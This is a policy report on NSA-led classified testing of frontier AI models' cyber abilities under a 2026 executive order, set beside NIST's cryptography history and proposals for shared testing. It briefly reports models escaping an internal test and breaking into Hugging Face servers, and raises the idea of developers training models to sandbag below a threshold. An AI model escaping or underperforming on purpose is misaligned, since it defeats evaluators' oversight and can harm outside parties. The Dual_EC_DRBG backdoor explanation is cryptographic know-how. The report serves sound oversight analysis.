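Anthropic described the NNSA's contribution, which consisted of a year of expert red-teaming, a usable list of warning signs and a check on the classifier's labels. The NSA's and the Pentagon's work in TRAINS is much harder to assess. NIST has named them as members and praised their expertise, but it does not appear to have published an example of a danger they found that civilian testers had missed.

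Military and intelligence agencies can probably help most where the relevant facts are secret. Much of the information about how nuclear weapons work is classified, so civilian testers cannot check all of a model's answers themselves. In cybersecurity, the Kimi K3 evaluation shows that testers can learn a lot from a university benchmark and a simulated network, but intelligence agencies may know of attack methods that neither test includes.

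None of this cooperation gives CAISI's testers access to the agencies' own AI. Even if the Army headquarters buys a model that CAISI has already examined, the officers might learn from the evaluation that the model is good at hacking, but not how often it gets a summary wrong.

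## Frontier model testing led by the NSA

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, changed who leads government tests of commercial models' hacking abilities. In the TRAINS Taskforce, a civilian institute ran the tests and could ask the NSA for help. Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to need early review, and the agencies in charge only have to consult NIST, CAISI's parent body.

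### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required a secret test and a voluntary review programme within 60 days. The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) were to build them.

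The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for "advanced cyber capabilities". Unlike the public benchmark that CAISI used on Kimi K3, a classified one could include unpublished flaws or copies of networks that the government defends, though its contents are secret. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and The Next Web reports that the thresholds are also classified.

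The order has the NSA director make "such a determination" after consulting White House advisers, the cybersecurity agency and others in the Pentagon. The director need not consult the Commerce Department. "Such a determination" most naturally refers to the threshold, but it could also cover the verdict on each model. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, took it to include deciding when to share results with developers.

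Under the order's voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The partners get the model before the public does, and the order sets no limit on how long they may have it to themselves.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, so an agency cannot cite section 3 as its power to block a release. It can still use its powers under other laws, which the order does not change.

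### One model's route through the review

Suppose a California company has nearly finished Larch, a model that writes software and is unusually good at finding security flaws. Larch is closed, meaning customers can use it through the company's service but cannot download it. The company asks the government whether Larch is covered, and NSA testers run the benchmark. The company would presumably learn the result, but the order requires officials to share assessments only "as appropriate", so its engineers might never find out which attack Larch carried out during the test.

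The NSA might still test Larch if its developer stayed out of the framework. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking, and quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology advocacy group: "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all." The NSA would need access to the model, but it could buy that once Larch was on sale.

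If Larch is covered and the company agrees, the government gets the model for up to 30 days. Axios's *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reports that the models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who opened them. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions close to the finished product. Testing a nearly finished version means the results apply to what customers will get, but it leaves engineers little time to fix problems before release.

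The company and the government next choose the trusted partners. A rural hospital could be one, because section 2 of the order tells the cybersecurity agency to help hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. The hospital could use Larch to find security flaws in its network before criminals can buy the same tool. The company then releases Larch to everyone. The order does not require anyone to publish the test result.

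| Step | What the developer knows | What a rival knows | What a rural hospital knows | What a voter knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA runs the benchmark | That it asked for the test, but not the tasks | The framework's rules, if officials shared them, but nothing about Larch | Nothing | That a secret benchmark exists |
| The director decides | Probably the verdict, perhaps the score, not the threshold | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
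| The government uses Larch for up to 30 days | What officials choose to tell it | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Trusted partners get Larch | Who its partners are | What the developer announces | What it learns by using Larch, if chosen | What the developer announces |
| Public release | How customers use Larch | What it learns by buying access | What it learns by buying access | That Larch is on sale, but not what the NSA found |

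### How the arrangement took shape

In May, before the order, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models. On 9 June, a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Officials had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing the results of its frontier model tests. The instruction is not public.

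Three days later the Commerce Department put pressure on Anthropic outside the voluntary framework. *Complaint* (2026), from a later lawsuit by the non-profit group Protect Democracy, says that the department's export control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. The bureau relied on an export power that nobody had used on an AI model before. At first, only partners designated by the government regained access to Mythos 5. The bureau lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

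On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said it was doing so at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The partners therefore had exclusive access to the model for about two weeks, before the framework was finished.

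On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, Budd wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He praised the NSA's expertise and did not ask them to reduce its role. He asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside the other agencies and publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about insecure Chinese models.

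CAISI has published at least one result since the reported halt, an assessment of Kimi K3 with its British counterpart in July. The instruction may have exempted Chinese models, or officials may have relaxed it for a time. CAISI does not appear to have published another model evaluation by early December, and ABC News said in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

The White House finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was complete but would not describe it, telling reporters that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the government would broadcast them. Staff reviewed the text with selected companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*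 (2026) reported that uninvited companies, researchers and allied governments would have to guess at its contents. It was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner.

According to details that sources leaked to Axios, the framework covered only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define those capabilities or risks. It excluded open models, which anyone can download, and seemed likely to exclude many companies with less advanced systems.

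At the end of August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. The deputy director would not name the companies taking part. The remark suggests that the agency wants much broader access than the framework provides, though it needs no permission to test models it can download.

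### The lawsuit over the framework's text

Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August and sued them on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. The defendants are the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau, but not the NSA. The group asked for the unclassified rules (the text, the participants, the legal authority and the criteria for choosing partners), not the classified benchmark or its thresholds. It does not object to testing. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, writes for Protect Democracy that frontier models should undergo rigorous safety and security tests.

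The two sides reached an agreement in September, and the group narrowed its request. On 30 October the government nevertheless refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the refusal letter and its index, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages:

- The framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record on legal authority.
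- 28 messages to AI companies, totalling 46 pages, that identify partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The government claims that releasing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security". The exemption it cites covers only properly classified information, but in August an official treated the framework as unclassified. Unless the framework has been classified since or the official was wrong, this exemption does not apply. The government also cites other exemptions, which protect internal deliberations and information shared under a 2015 cybersecurity law. No court appears to have ruled on the refusal, and the text was apparently still unpublished in early December.

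The first message about partners in the index is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished the rules. The government says the partners come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. If that is the usual route, a rural hospital that buys nothing from Larch's developer has a poor chance of early access, even though the order mentions rural hospitals.

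Congress also lacks information about the order's clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched in July as GOLD EAGLE. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes, so a hospital might benefit from it without using a covered model. A senior official acknowledged that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without legal protections for companies that share information. Congress has to keep renewing those protections, but Protect Democracy complains that legislators have not seen the programme's terms.

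### CAISI's officials and the White House

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, the recipients of Budd's letter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making AI decisions.

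In November, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (PBS News, 2026), an AP story on the centre's informal reporting line, still described CAISI as an independent division of the Commerce Department. It is unclear whether the three transfers have taken place.

The move could help CAISI, which Reuters notes has a role in testing models under the framework. Its staff may have more influence over decisions if they work near the people who make them. But the White House has reportedly stopped the centre's publications and has refused to release the framework. Evaluators will find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses their managers if those managers also decide when a model may launch.

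### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), they announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. Section 3 covers access to models before release, not companies' research, so it gives the NSA no evident power to enforce its request. The agency also has two interests here, because it breaks other countries' codes and protects American ones. Keeping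 a weakness secret gives defenders time to replace a code but also leaves the NSA free to exploit the weakness.

### Why the NSA might be the right tester

The main argument for having the NSA lead testing is that it has secret knowledge of attacks. Without that knowledge, a civilian tester might give Larch a high score for a clever attack that any well-run network would stop, or overlook an unremarkable one that would succeed. In May, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the spy agencies not to have early access to models useful for hacking and cyberdefence, according to Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). He also wanted a role for the Commerce Department.

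Secrecy also keeps developers from training a model on the test tasks, as it does in NIST's AITE programme. In the NSA-led testing, developers might even train a model to do badly so that it stays below the threshold. This is a reason to hide the tasks, but a much weaker reason to hide the framework's procedures, since a developer cannot train a model on the rules for choosing partners. NIST, for example, publishes AITE's rules while keeping its tasks secret.

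The NSA can also store an unreleased model more safely than most civilian bodies, and Larch would be a prime target for theft. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive model details and data on cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers. The logs and secure rooms that Axios described would reduce this risk but not remove it.

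There is little evidence for another argument supporters might make, that one agency can act faster than a committee. Axios reported that officials from several parts of the administration would review models, and the civilian institutes needed only a week to test Kimi K3.

### Objections and gaps

The NSA's director sets the threshold and probably decides which models cross it. A low threshold gives the government early access to more models, and the agency's deputy director has said the agency wants all of them. It may also want them for its own operations. Larch, for example, would be a good hacking tool, and the agency could have it up to 30 days before anyone outside the company and the government. The order's "use" requirements for access might forbid this, but they are not public. The duty to consult other officials and the extra work of testing more models give some protection against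 a self-serving threshold, but neither is a substitute for an outside check. Cryptographers have raised similar worries about the agency's role in civilian standards.

Outsiders also cannot repeat the test, which matters because results vary by chance. Suppose a model reaches the threshold if it succeeds in at least five of ten simulated attacks. A model with a long-run success rate of 40 percent would reach it in about 37 percent of tests. Two models with this same success rate would get different verdicts almost half the time, and one company could lose a month of sales while its rival lost none. The NSA may run enough attempts to avoid this, but nobody outside can confirm it unless the government gives access to outside assessors with security clearances. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects more generally to relying on "institutional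 faith rather than verifiable evidence".

The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would stay below the threshold. The framework's reported reference to "national security risks" might be broad enough to include such a model, and CAISI's own agreements still allow tests for biological and chemical dangers. But if CAISI no longer publishes its findings, the public will learn little about those dangers either.

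Testing what a model can do on request may also miss what it does without being asked. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a report on the incident, and two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts. Protect Democracy points out that developers now working on safeguards against such escapes cannot know whether the government's review checks for them.

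Excluding open models leaves a different gap in the testing. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) also reports the exclusion, and that Cairncross wants American open-source AI adopted worldwide. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot recall it, and users can remove its safeguards. An early test would therefore be more useful for an open model than for Larch, whose developer can still restrict it after release. The exclusion makes more sense as economic policy, since a month's delay could help Chinese developers, who already lead in open models.

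In July, the Congressional Research Service identified three more ways dangerous models could escape review: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order provided no new money and left the resources and roles for benchmarking unclear. Companies that do take part may face probing questions about their training data and their own safety tests. The Service suggested that Congress could consider whether to keep the voluntary approach or require tests of some models before release.

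Developers may be less free to decline than the order implies. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the arrangement de facto licensing and sees the June export controls as a threat to every developer, though it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The controls do not contradict section 3(c), because the Commerce Department used a separate power, but a company that saw Anthropic lose its customers in 90 minutes has good reason to cooperate. If developers cooperate under this pressure, the framework has fewer gaps in coverage than the Congressional Research Service feared, but the pressure also makes its secrecy harder to defend.

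The think tank also imagines the government approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that officials have favoured anyone, but the secrecy would make any favouritism hard to detect. A rival that suspected unfair treatment could not compare its case with Larch's, and the order gives nobody a right to sue under it. If the government published the seven-page framework, companies could check whether officials had followed it. Publishing the partners' names would also let voters see who had benefited.

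## The NSA's record in civilian cryptography standards

The NSA has advised civilian officials on encryption standards since the 1970s, even though part of its job is to break codes. Enough is now public about the older standards to compare what outsiders suspected at the time with what the agency did.

### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, asked for proposals for an encryption method to protect the government's unclassified data. It asked the NSA to help evaluate them and chose an IBM design, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

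DES scrambles a message with a secret key of 56 bits, or ones and zeros. An attacker who knows no shortcut must try the possible keys one by one, and each extra bit doubles their number. IBM's earlier cipher, Lucifer, had used 128 bits. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough. In an outside review of NIST, VCAT's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), the computer scientist Edward Felten wrote that he knew of no technical reason to cut the key from the 64 bits first proposed for DES to 56. The cut made the search 256 times shorter. Steven Lipner of Microsoft, another reviewer, noted that a key shorter than Lucifer's made the chips of the time easier to build.

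Outsiders could judge the key length because the bureau had published the algorithm. Most participants at a 1976 workshop thought that engineers could build a key-searching machine within two to ten years for $10–12 million, and that it would take six months to ten years to try every key. In 1998 a digital rights group built one for $250,000 that found a key in a few days, according to eWeek's *We Owe Much to DES*.

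Critics could not judge the S-boxes, eight tables inside DES that each turn six input bits into four output bits. IBM would not disclose all its reasons for choosing them, and said the NSA had asked it to keep sensitive test findings private. Critics suspected a back door, a hidden weakness that would let the agency read messages without the key.

The explanation came out almost two decades later. Around 1990, academics published a technique called differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker gets the target to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the differences pass through the tables. Against DES, the attack needed more than 100 trillion chosen messages, which made it impractical. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, then disclosed that his team at IBM had known the technique by 1974 and had designed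 the tables to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept its reasons secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack and reduced the United States' lead over other countries.

It is still unclear how much credit the NSA deserves. Felten credits the agency with improving the tables, the Senate committee found that it "indirectly assisted" with them, and Coppersmith describes IBM doing its own design work with technical advice from the NSA. The secrecy left designers elsewhere unaware that they had to defend against the attack, which researchers later used to break versions of FEAL, a Japanese cipher.

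### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption software needs random numbers to make its keys. A computer usually collects a little real randomness and stretches it into a longer sequence of numbers with a generator, a procedure that keeps a secret internal number called the state. At each step the generator computes an output and a new state. Anyone who learns the state can predict every later output and so work out the keys made from them.

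Dual_EC_DRBG uses two public constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on the curve by a whole number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover that number from the original point and the result. When its state is *s*, the generator derives its output from *s* × Q and its next state from *s* × P.

Some number *d* always exists for which P = *d* × Q. An attacker who knows *d* can multiply the output point, *s* × Q, by *d* to get *s* × P, which reveals the next state. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, but the attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities.

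The NSA supplied the constants P and Q for Dual_EC_DRBG. Anyone who chose *d* first and used it to make one point from the other would know *d*, while someone who was only given the points could not calculate it. The constants look equally random however they were made, so nobody can tell by inspecting them whether their maker kept a back door.

In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked a colleague on the standards committee where Q came from. The colleague replied that it was in essence the public half of a random private key. He added that the NSA had rejected a safer way of generating Q and that he was not allowed to discuss the idea publicly, according to *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015). Committee members knew by 2005 that a back door was possible. The NSA said only that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way".

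In the first half of 2006, academics also showed that the generator's output was measurably biased. Discarding more bits of each output would have reduced the bias and, as it turned out, made a back door impractical. NIST published the standard in June 2006 without that change. The standard let users generate their own constants but advised against it, and products had to use the NSA's constants to get government certification.

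Two Microsoft researchers described the possible back door at a public conference in August 2007. In response to criticism, NIST said it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number, and it kept the standard. In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) reports that NIST advised people in September 2013 to stop using the generator and withdrew its support in April 2014.

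Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow. He also said nobody had shown that the attack worked in practice with constants of their own. But Bernstein and colleagues had posted such a demonstration a month earlier. They replaced the constants in several encryption products with ones whose *d* they knew, then broke secure web connections. Most of their tests took between a few seconds and about three hours.

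Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA knows *d* for the original constants. Felten thought it "highly likely" that the agency had created a back door, and its refusal to generate Q in a way others could check is hard to explain otherwise. The evidence against NIST is weaker. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer who took part in the 2014 review, found NIST negligent but could not tell whether it had been complicit.

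### Open competitions

NIST had already used a better method to replace DES. In 1997 it invited cryptographers worldwide to propose an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) and published the 15 designs it accepted so that rival teams could attack them. At the first public meeting, competitors found a weakness in the way Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, used its key. NIST selected five finalists and in 2000 chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. The NSA contributed openly by publishing tests of how the finalists would perform in hardware.

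The NSA later approved AES for protecting Top Secret information. That is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence of AES's strength than it seems, because NIST said the Pentagon had also been using Dual_EC_DRBG. An agency could safely use a generator with a back door if it were sure nobody else had the secret number. The years of public attempts to break AES are better evidence.

In 2016 NIST began a similar process for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It accepted 69 designs for the first round and issued the first three standards in August 2024. SIKE, a candidate that a closed committee might have standardised, remained under consideration until 2022, when two researchers in Belgium broke it in about an hour on a single processor core.

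These competitions are slow, and the public doesn't see what government agencies tell each other in private during them. AES took nearly five years and the first post-quantum standards almost eight. In 2022 Daniel Bernstein, who had helped design several post-quantum candidates, sued NIST for records of the NSA's involvement.

### The 2014 review and NIST's new rules

After the Snowden disclosures, NIST asked its outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT), to examine how it made cryptographic standards. Seven experts formed a panel and wrote individual reports. They praised NIST's candour, but some documents were awaiting clearance, including correspondence that the NSA had to review, and the NSA sent nobody to the panel's main meeting.

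NIST's staff told the panel that they had considered whether Dual_EC_DRBG contained a back door, when they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could contain one. Felten found that NIST had employed no expert on elliptic curves. Kelsey had written in notes on a draft that he had reached "the limit of my competence" and asked others, including the NSA's staff, to check his text.

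VCAT recommended more in-house experts, open competitions where appropriate, and a clearer relationship with the NSA. It concluded that NIST could take the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess it and to reject it.

Federal law requires NIST to consult the NSA and several other agencies on these standards, partly to keep them compatible with those for national security systems, but it does not require NIST to follow their advice. However, a 1989 agreement between NIST and the NSA let either agency refer a dispute to the commerce and defense secretaries, and potentially to the president, and barred action until the dispute was resolved. Felten warned that the NSA might have read this as a veto. A 2010 version dropped the provision, although a joint working group still had to review NIST's technical work before publication.

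The rules that NIST (2016) adopted after the review address most of what went wrong:

- NIST publicly acknowledges every contribution that significantly affects a standard, and names the agency if its employees designed an algorithm. It may have to leave out individuals, because the law protects the names of some NSA staff.
- Each new algorithm comes with an explanation of its design, including the origin of any constants.
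- NIST publishes comments on drafts and its responses. If secret information affects a standard, NIST tries to publish a meaningful summary.
- NIST makes the final decision itself.

The NSA's technical staff still meet with NIST's every month, and outsiders must trust NIST to decide which contributions were significant. NIST also promised to review the rules every five years, but the newest item on its *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* page is still the March 2016 release of the rules.

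### When outsiders could trust the result

The three episodes suggest four conditions under which outsiders can trust a standard that an intelligence agency helped to make.

| Condition | DES | Dual_EC_DRBG | AES and post-quantum standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Not for the tables until 1994 | No, the origin of the constants was secret | Yes, including reports on why NIST kept or dropped candidates |
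| Public analysis | Of the algorithm, but without the design criteria | Yes, but NIST did not act on it | Yes, for years before the decision |
| Civilian decision-maker | Formally, but reliant on the NSA's expertise | Formally, but NIST deferred to the NSA | NIST, with help from outside experts |
| Named contributions | Only afterwards, in the Senate summary | No | Yes for the designs, less so for private advice |

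Public analysis did not protect users of Dual_EC_DRBG, because NIST ignored it. A civilian decision-maker needs enough expertise to understand a warning and enough independence to act on it. NIST could easily have removed the suspicion by generating new constants in public, as Felten suggested, without revealing any NSA secret.

Published reasons matter even when the agency is acting in good faith. In 1977 the NSA had a defensible reason for keeping quiet about the DES tables, but its later secrecy about Q probably hid a back door. Outsiders heard much the same explanation both times, so they could not tell the cases apart.

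### How far the comparison with AI testing holds

The NSA has similarly mixed motives in AI testing. CAISI's testers may also depend on the NSA's knowledge, as Kelsey did, and might struggle to challenge its verdict on a model's hacking skills. The civilian agency's legal position is weaker than in cryptography, because NIST makes the final decision on its cryptographic standards, whereas the NSA's director sets the threshold for covered frontier models.

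NIST's question about back doors also applies here. It is better for officials to ask whether the arrangement would let the NSA misuse its control of a secret threshold unnoticed than to ask whether the NSA would misuse it.

The comparison between ciphers and AI tests does not hold for full publication. Cryptographers design a cipher to stay secure even when an enemy knows everything about it except the key, so publishing it does not weaken it and encourages others to test it for free. A test of an AI model's dangerous abilities can lose its value once developers have seen the tasks, and some tasks might teach criminals a working attack.

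Outsiders are also less able to check an AI model than a cipher. Anyone can attack a published cipher on their own computer for years, but only people with access can test an unreleased model, and its successor may come out within months. If the reasons for a verdict on a model stayed secret as long as those for the DES tables, the model would be out of use by the time they were published.

Most of the four conditions can be met without publishing the tasks. The government could still explain how it chose a threshold, name the agencies that contributed and let a civilian body decide. Lipner's advice on cryptography also applies to AI. He recommended that if the NSA conducts a classified evaluation of a standard, NIST should make sure that an unclassified one with consistent results is published too. The public assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills shows that civilian testers can produce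 a similar unclassified evaluation, though it could not confirm a classified finding about an attack method it did not test.

The closest precedent for a classified AI benchmark may be a failed standard for encrypting telephone calls, which NIST approved in the early 1990s. It used a classified algorithm, and government agencies held the master keys so that police could listen under a court order. Companies and some members of Congress opposed it, and it had disappeared by the early 2000s. Customers could avoid it by buying other products, but AI developers cannot avoid the NSA's benchmark so easily, since the agency can test any model on sale.

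## Proposals for shared testing

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed that outside laboratories assess frontier models before the NSA and other agencies decide which are covered under Executive Order 14409. Other plans, some already in a presidential memorandum, would let civilian and security bodies share testers, methods or findings while keeping most of their secrets.

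### Outside assessors and published criteria

The assessors would be federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which work for US agencies under long-term contracts. An older count in the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* found 42 of them, sponsored by 12 agencies. The Pentagon would choose which ones could assess AI. The Federation of American Scientists names four candidates that already work with the agencies in charge of the benchmark, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

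The developer of Larch, the model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, would give the model to one of these centers. Cleared staff there would run the secret benchmark in a secure building and send the results to the agencies. The agencies would still decide whether Larch is a covered model, and the tasks would stay secret. But an NSA director who wanted to decide differently would have to overrule a laboratory's written result.

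Under the other half of the proposal, NIST would consult the heads of the NSA and the cybersecurity agency, then publish criteria for the trusted partners who get a covered model early. The criteria would be based on what an organisation does, so a rural hospital might qualify because it runs the only emergency room in the county, even if it buys nothing from Larch's developer. Publishing the criteria would cost little and reveal nothing about the benchmark, so NIST could do it even if the Pentagon rejected the idea of outside assessors.

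The Federation of American Scientists models its plan on FedRAMP, the federal approval scheme for cloud services. Under FedRAMP's traditional process, an accredited outside assessor tests a cloud service against published security requirements, officials decide whether to approve it, and other agencies can rely on the same test. The plan also separates the assessor from the decision-maker, but it avoids one weakness of FedRAMP, which is that cloud companies usually pay their own assessors. The plan's assessors would be FFRDCs, which the government funds and whose outside work it restricts.

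The comparison is less helpful on openness and speed. Anyone can read FedRAMP's requirements, so a company that fails can see why, whereas Larch's developer might never learn which task Larch had passed or failed. FedRAMP approvals have often taken far longer than the 30 days of early access the order allows, though FedRAMP now has a faster process called 20x. Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that the AI company Perplexity was the first to complete the full 20x process at the level closest to the old "moderate" one.

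The Federation of American Scientists accepts that adding an assessor takes time and money, but considers this manageable because the centers already have Pentagon contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. However, those staff presumably have other work, and the order provided no new funding.

A bigger difficulty is that FFRDCs are independent of AI companies but not of their sponsors, with whom they must have a long-term strategic relationship. The NSA sponsors one of the four candidates, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. That center would check models against a threshold set by the agency that funds it. The other three have Pentagon sponsors, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. A Department of Energy laboratory would be more independent.

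Congress might also have trouble learning what the assessors found. *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* (Will, 2026) reports that an executive order of 20 November 2026 tells agencies to consider ending contracts with companies that fail to report congressional requests to the White House or ignore its instructions on what to withhold. If the order covers FFRDCs, which is unclear, a committee that asks an assessor about Larch may receive only what the White House allows.

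### Civilian experts with clearances

The government could also give security clearances to individual experts from universities and testing organisations. These experts would see the classified tasks and results and give the public their general judgement. But the clearance investigation can take months, the experts have to work in secure rooms, and those with access to the most sensitive material must submit related writing for review before they publish it.

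NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, gives the Office of Personnel Management until about 3 October to begin creating an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of people from outside government. The reserve's members would support federal work on AI and national security "as needed". The memorandum does not specify whether they would test systems, who would pay them or whether they would all need clearances.

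The reserve could relieve a shortage of AI experts. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that militaries around the world worry about lacking the expertise to update their doctrine and rules. But experts add little independence if the agency decides when to call them and what they examine. Congress could make the reserve more independent by letting its auditor, GAO, call on it too. A statistician with a security clearance could then check how often the software that flagged Nadia at the border makes the same mistake with other travellers.

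Many of the best candidates will work for AI developers or own shares in them, so the reserve would need rules to keep people from testing a competitor's model. It would also need a way for experts to report dangerous faults, because a cleared expert cannot take them to a newspaper and an agency can end the expert's access. A guaranteed right to report to an inspector general and the intelligence committees would make it harder for an agency to silence an expert by threatening to end that access.

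### One test method, separate secret data

Two organisations can compare results without showing each other their test data if they use the same test method. Suppose a civilian institute writes a test for translation models that specifies how to choose 400 sentences, how people should grade the translations, and what counts as a serious error, such as a missing "not". An immigration office runs the test on asylum interviews and finds 12 serious errors (3 percent), while an intelligence agency runs it on intercepted calls and finds 36 (9 percent).

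The rates have 95 percent confidence intervals of about 2 to 5 percent for the interviews and 7 to 12 percent for the calls, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The agency can publish its 9 percent figure without releasing the calls.

The gap could still come from differences in grading. To check this, the institute could give both offices the same 50 public translations, 25 of which contain a known error. Suppose the agency's graders catch 24 of the errors and the immigration office's graders catch only 12. The immigration office's graders then probably missed about half of the real errors in its results. Correcting for missed errors raises the immigration office's error rate to about 6 percent and the agency's to just over 9, which removes roughly half the gap.

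This arrangement is cheap because each organisation pays for its own test and free software such as Britain's Inspect can run much of it. But outsiders cannot see whether the agency followed the rule for choosing sentences, so an agency that wanted a good score could pick clear recordings. An inspector general with access to the calls could draw a second sample and repeat the test.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes a similar plan within the Pentagon. The department would keep a repository of benchmarks, set standard safety thresholds for purchases and continue testing models after buying them, instead of relying on suppliers' tests. If the methods in that repository were unclassified, a civilian agency could use them too. NSPM-11 may instead lead to separate methods, because it gives NIST no part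 in writing the standard methods for security agencies. If those methods score errors differently from civilian ones, nobody will be able to make the comparison.

### The test range and the exchanges

NSPM-11 also calls for new places to test AI and new ways to pass models between agencies. By early September 2026, officials were to write a plan for secure computing facilities, including "an AI test range for national security use cases". The range would presumably be a sealed network with realistic data, where the Army could test how its triage program handles blast injuries before a medic relies on it.

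The range depends on funding from Congress. The White House also did not specify who may use it, though officials may consult other agencies about the plan "as appropriate". Civilian institutes would gain a lot from even a few weeks a year on the range, because some of their tests need classified facilities they do not own. In return, they could test their methods on military data and leave that data at the range.

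A separate order in NSPM-11 required the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the NSA and the intelligence director to start "joint AI data and model exchanges" by early October. Several enclaves, or separately secured networks, would have access. If one agency adapts a translation model to a rare dialect, another could use it without repeating the work. But the memorandum does not require agencies to attach test results to the models they share, so a flawed model could reach every agency on the exchange before anyone noticed. Attaching a short record of each model's version, tests, error rates and known faults would reduce this risk. Agencies could also give civilian users of the same underlying model an unclassified copy of this record.

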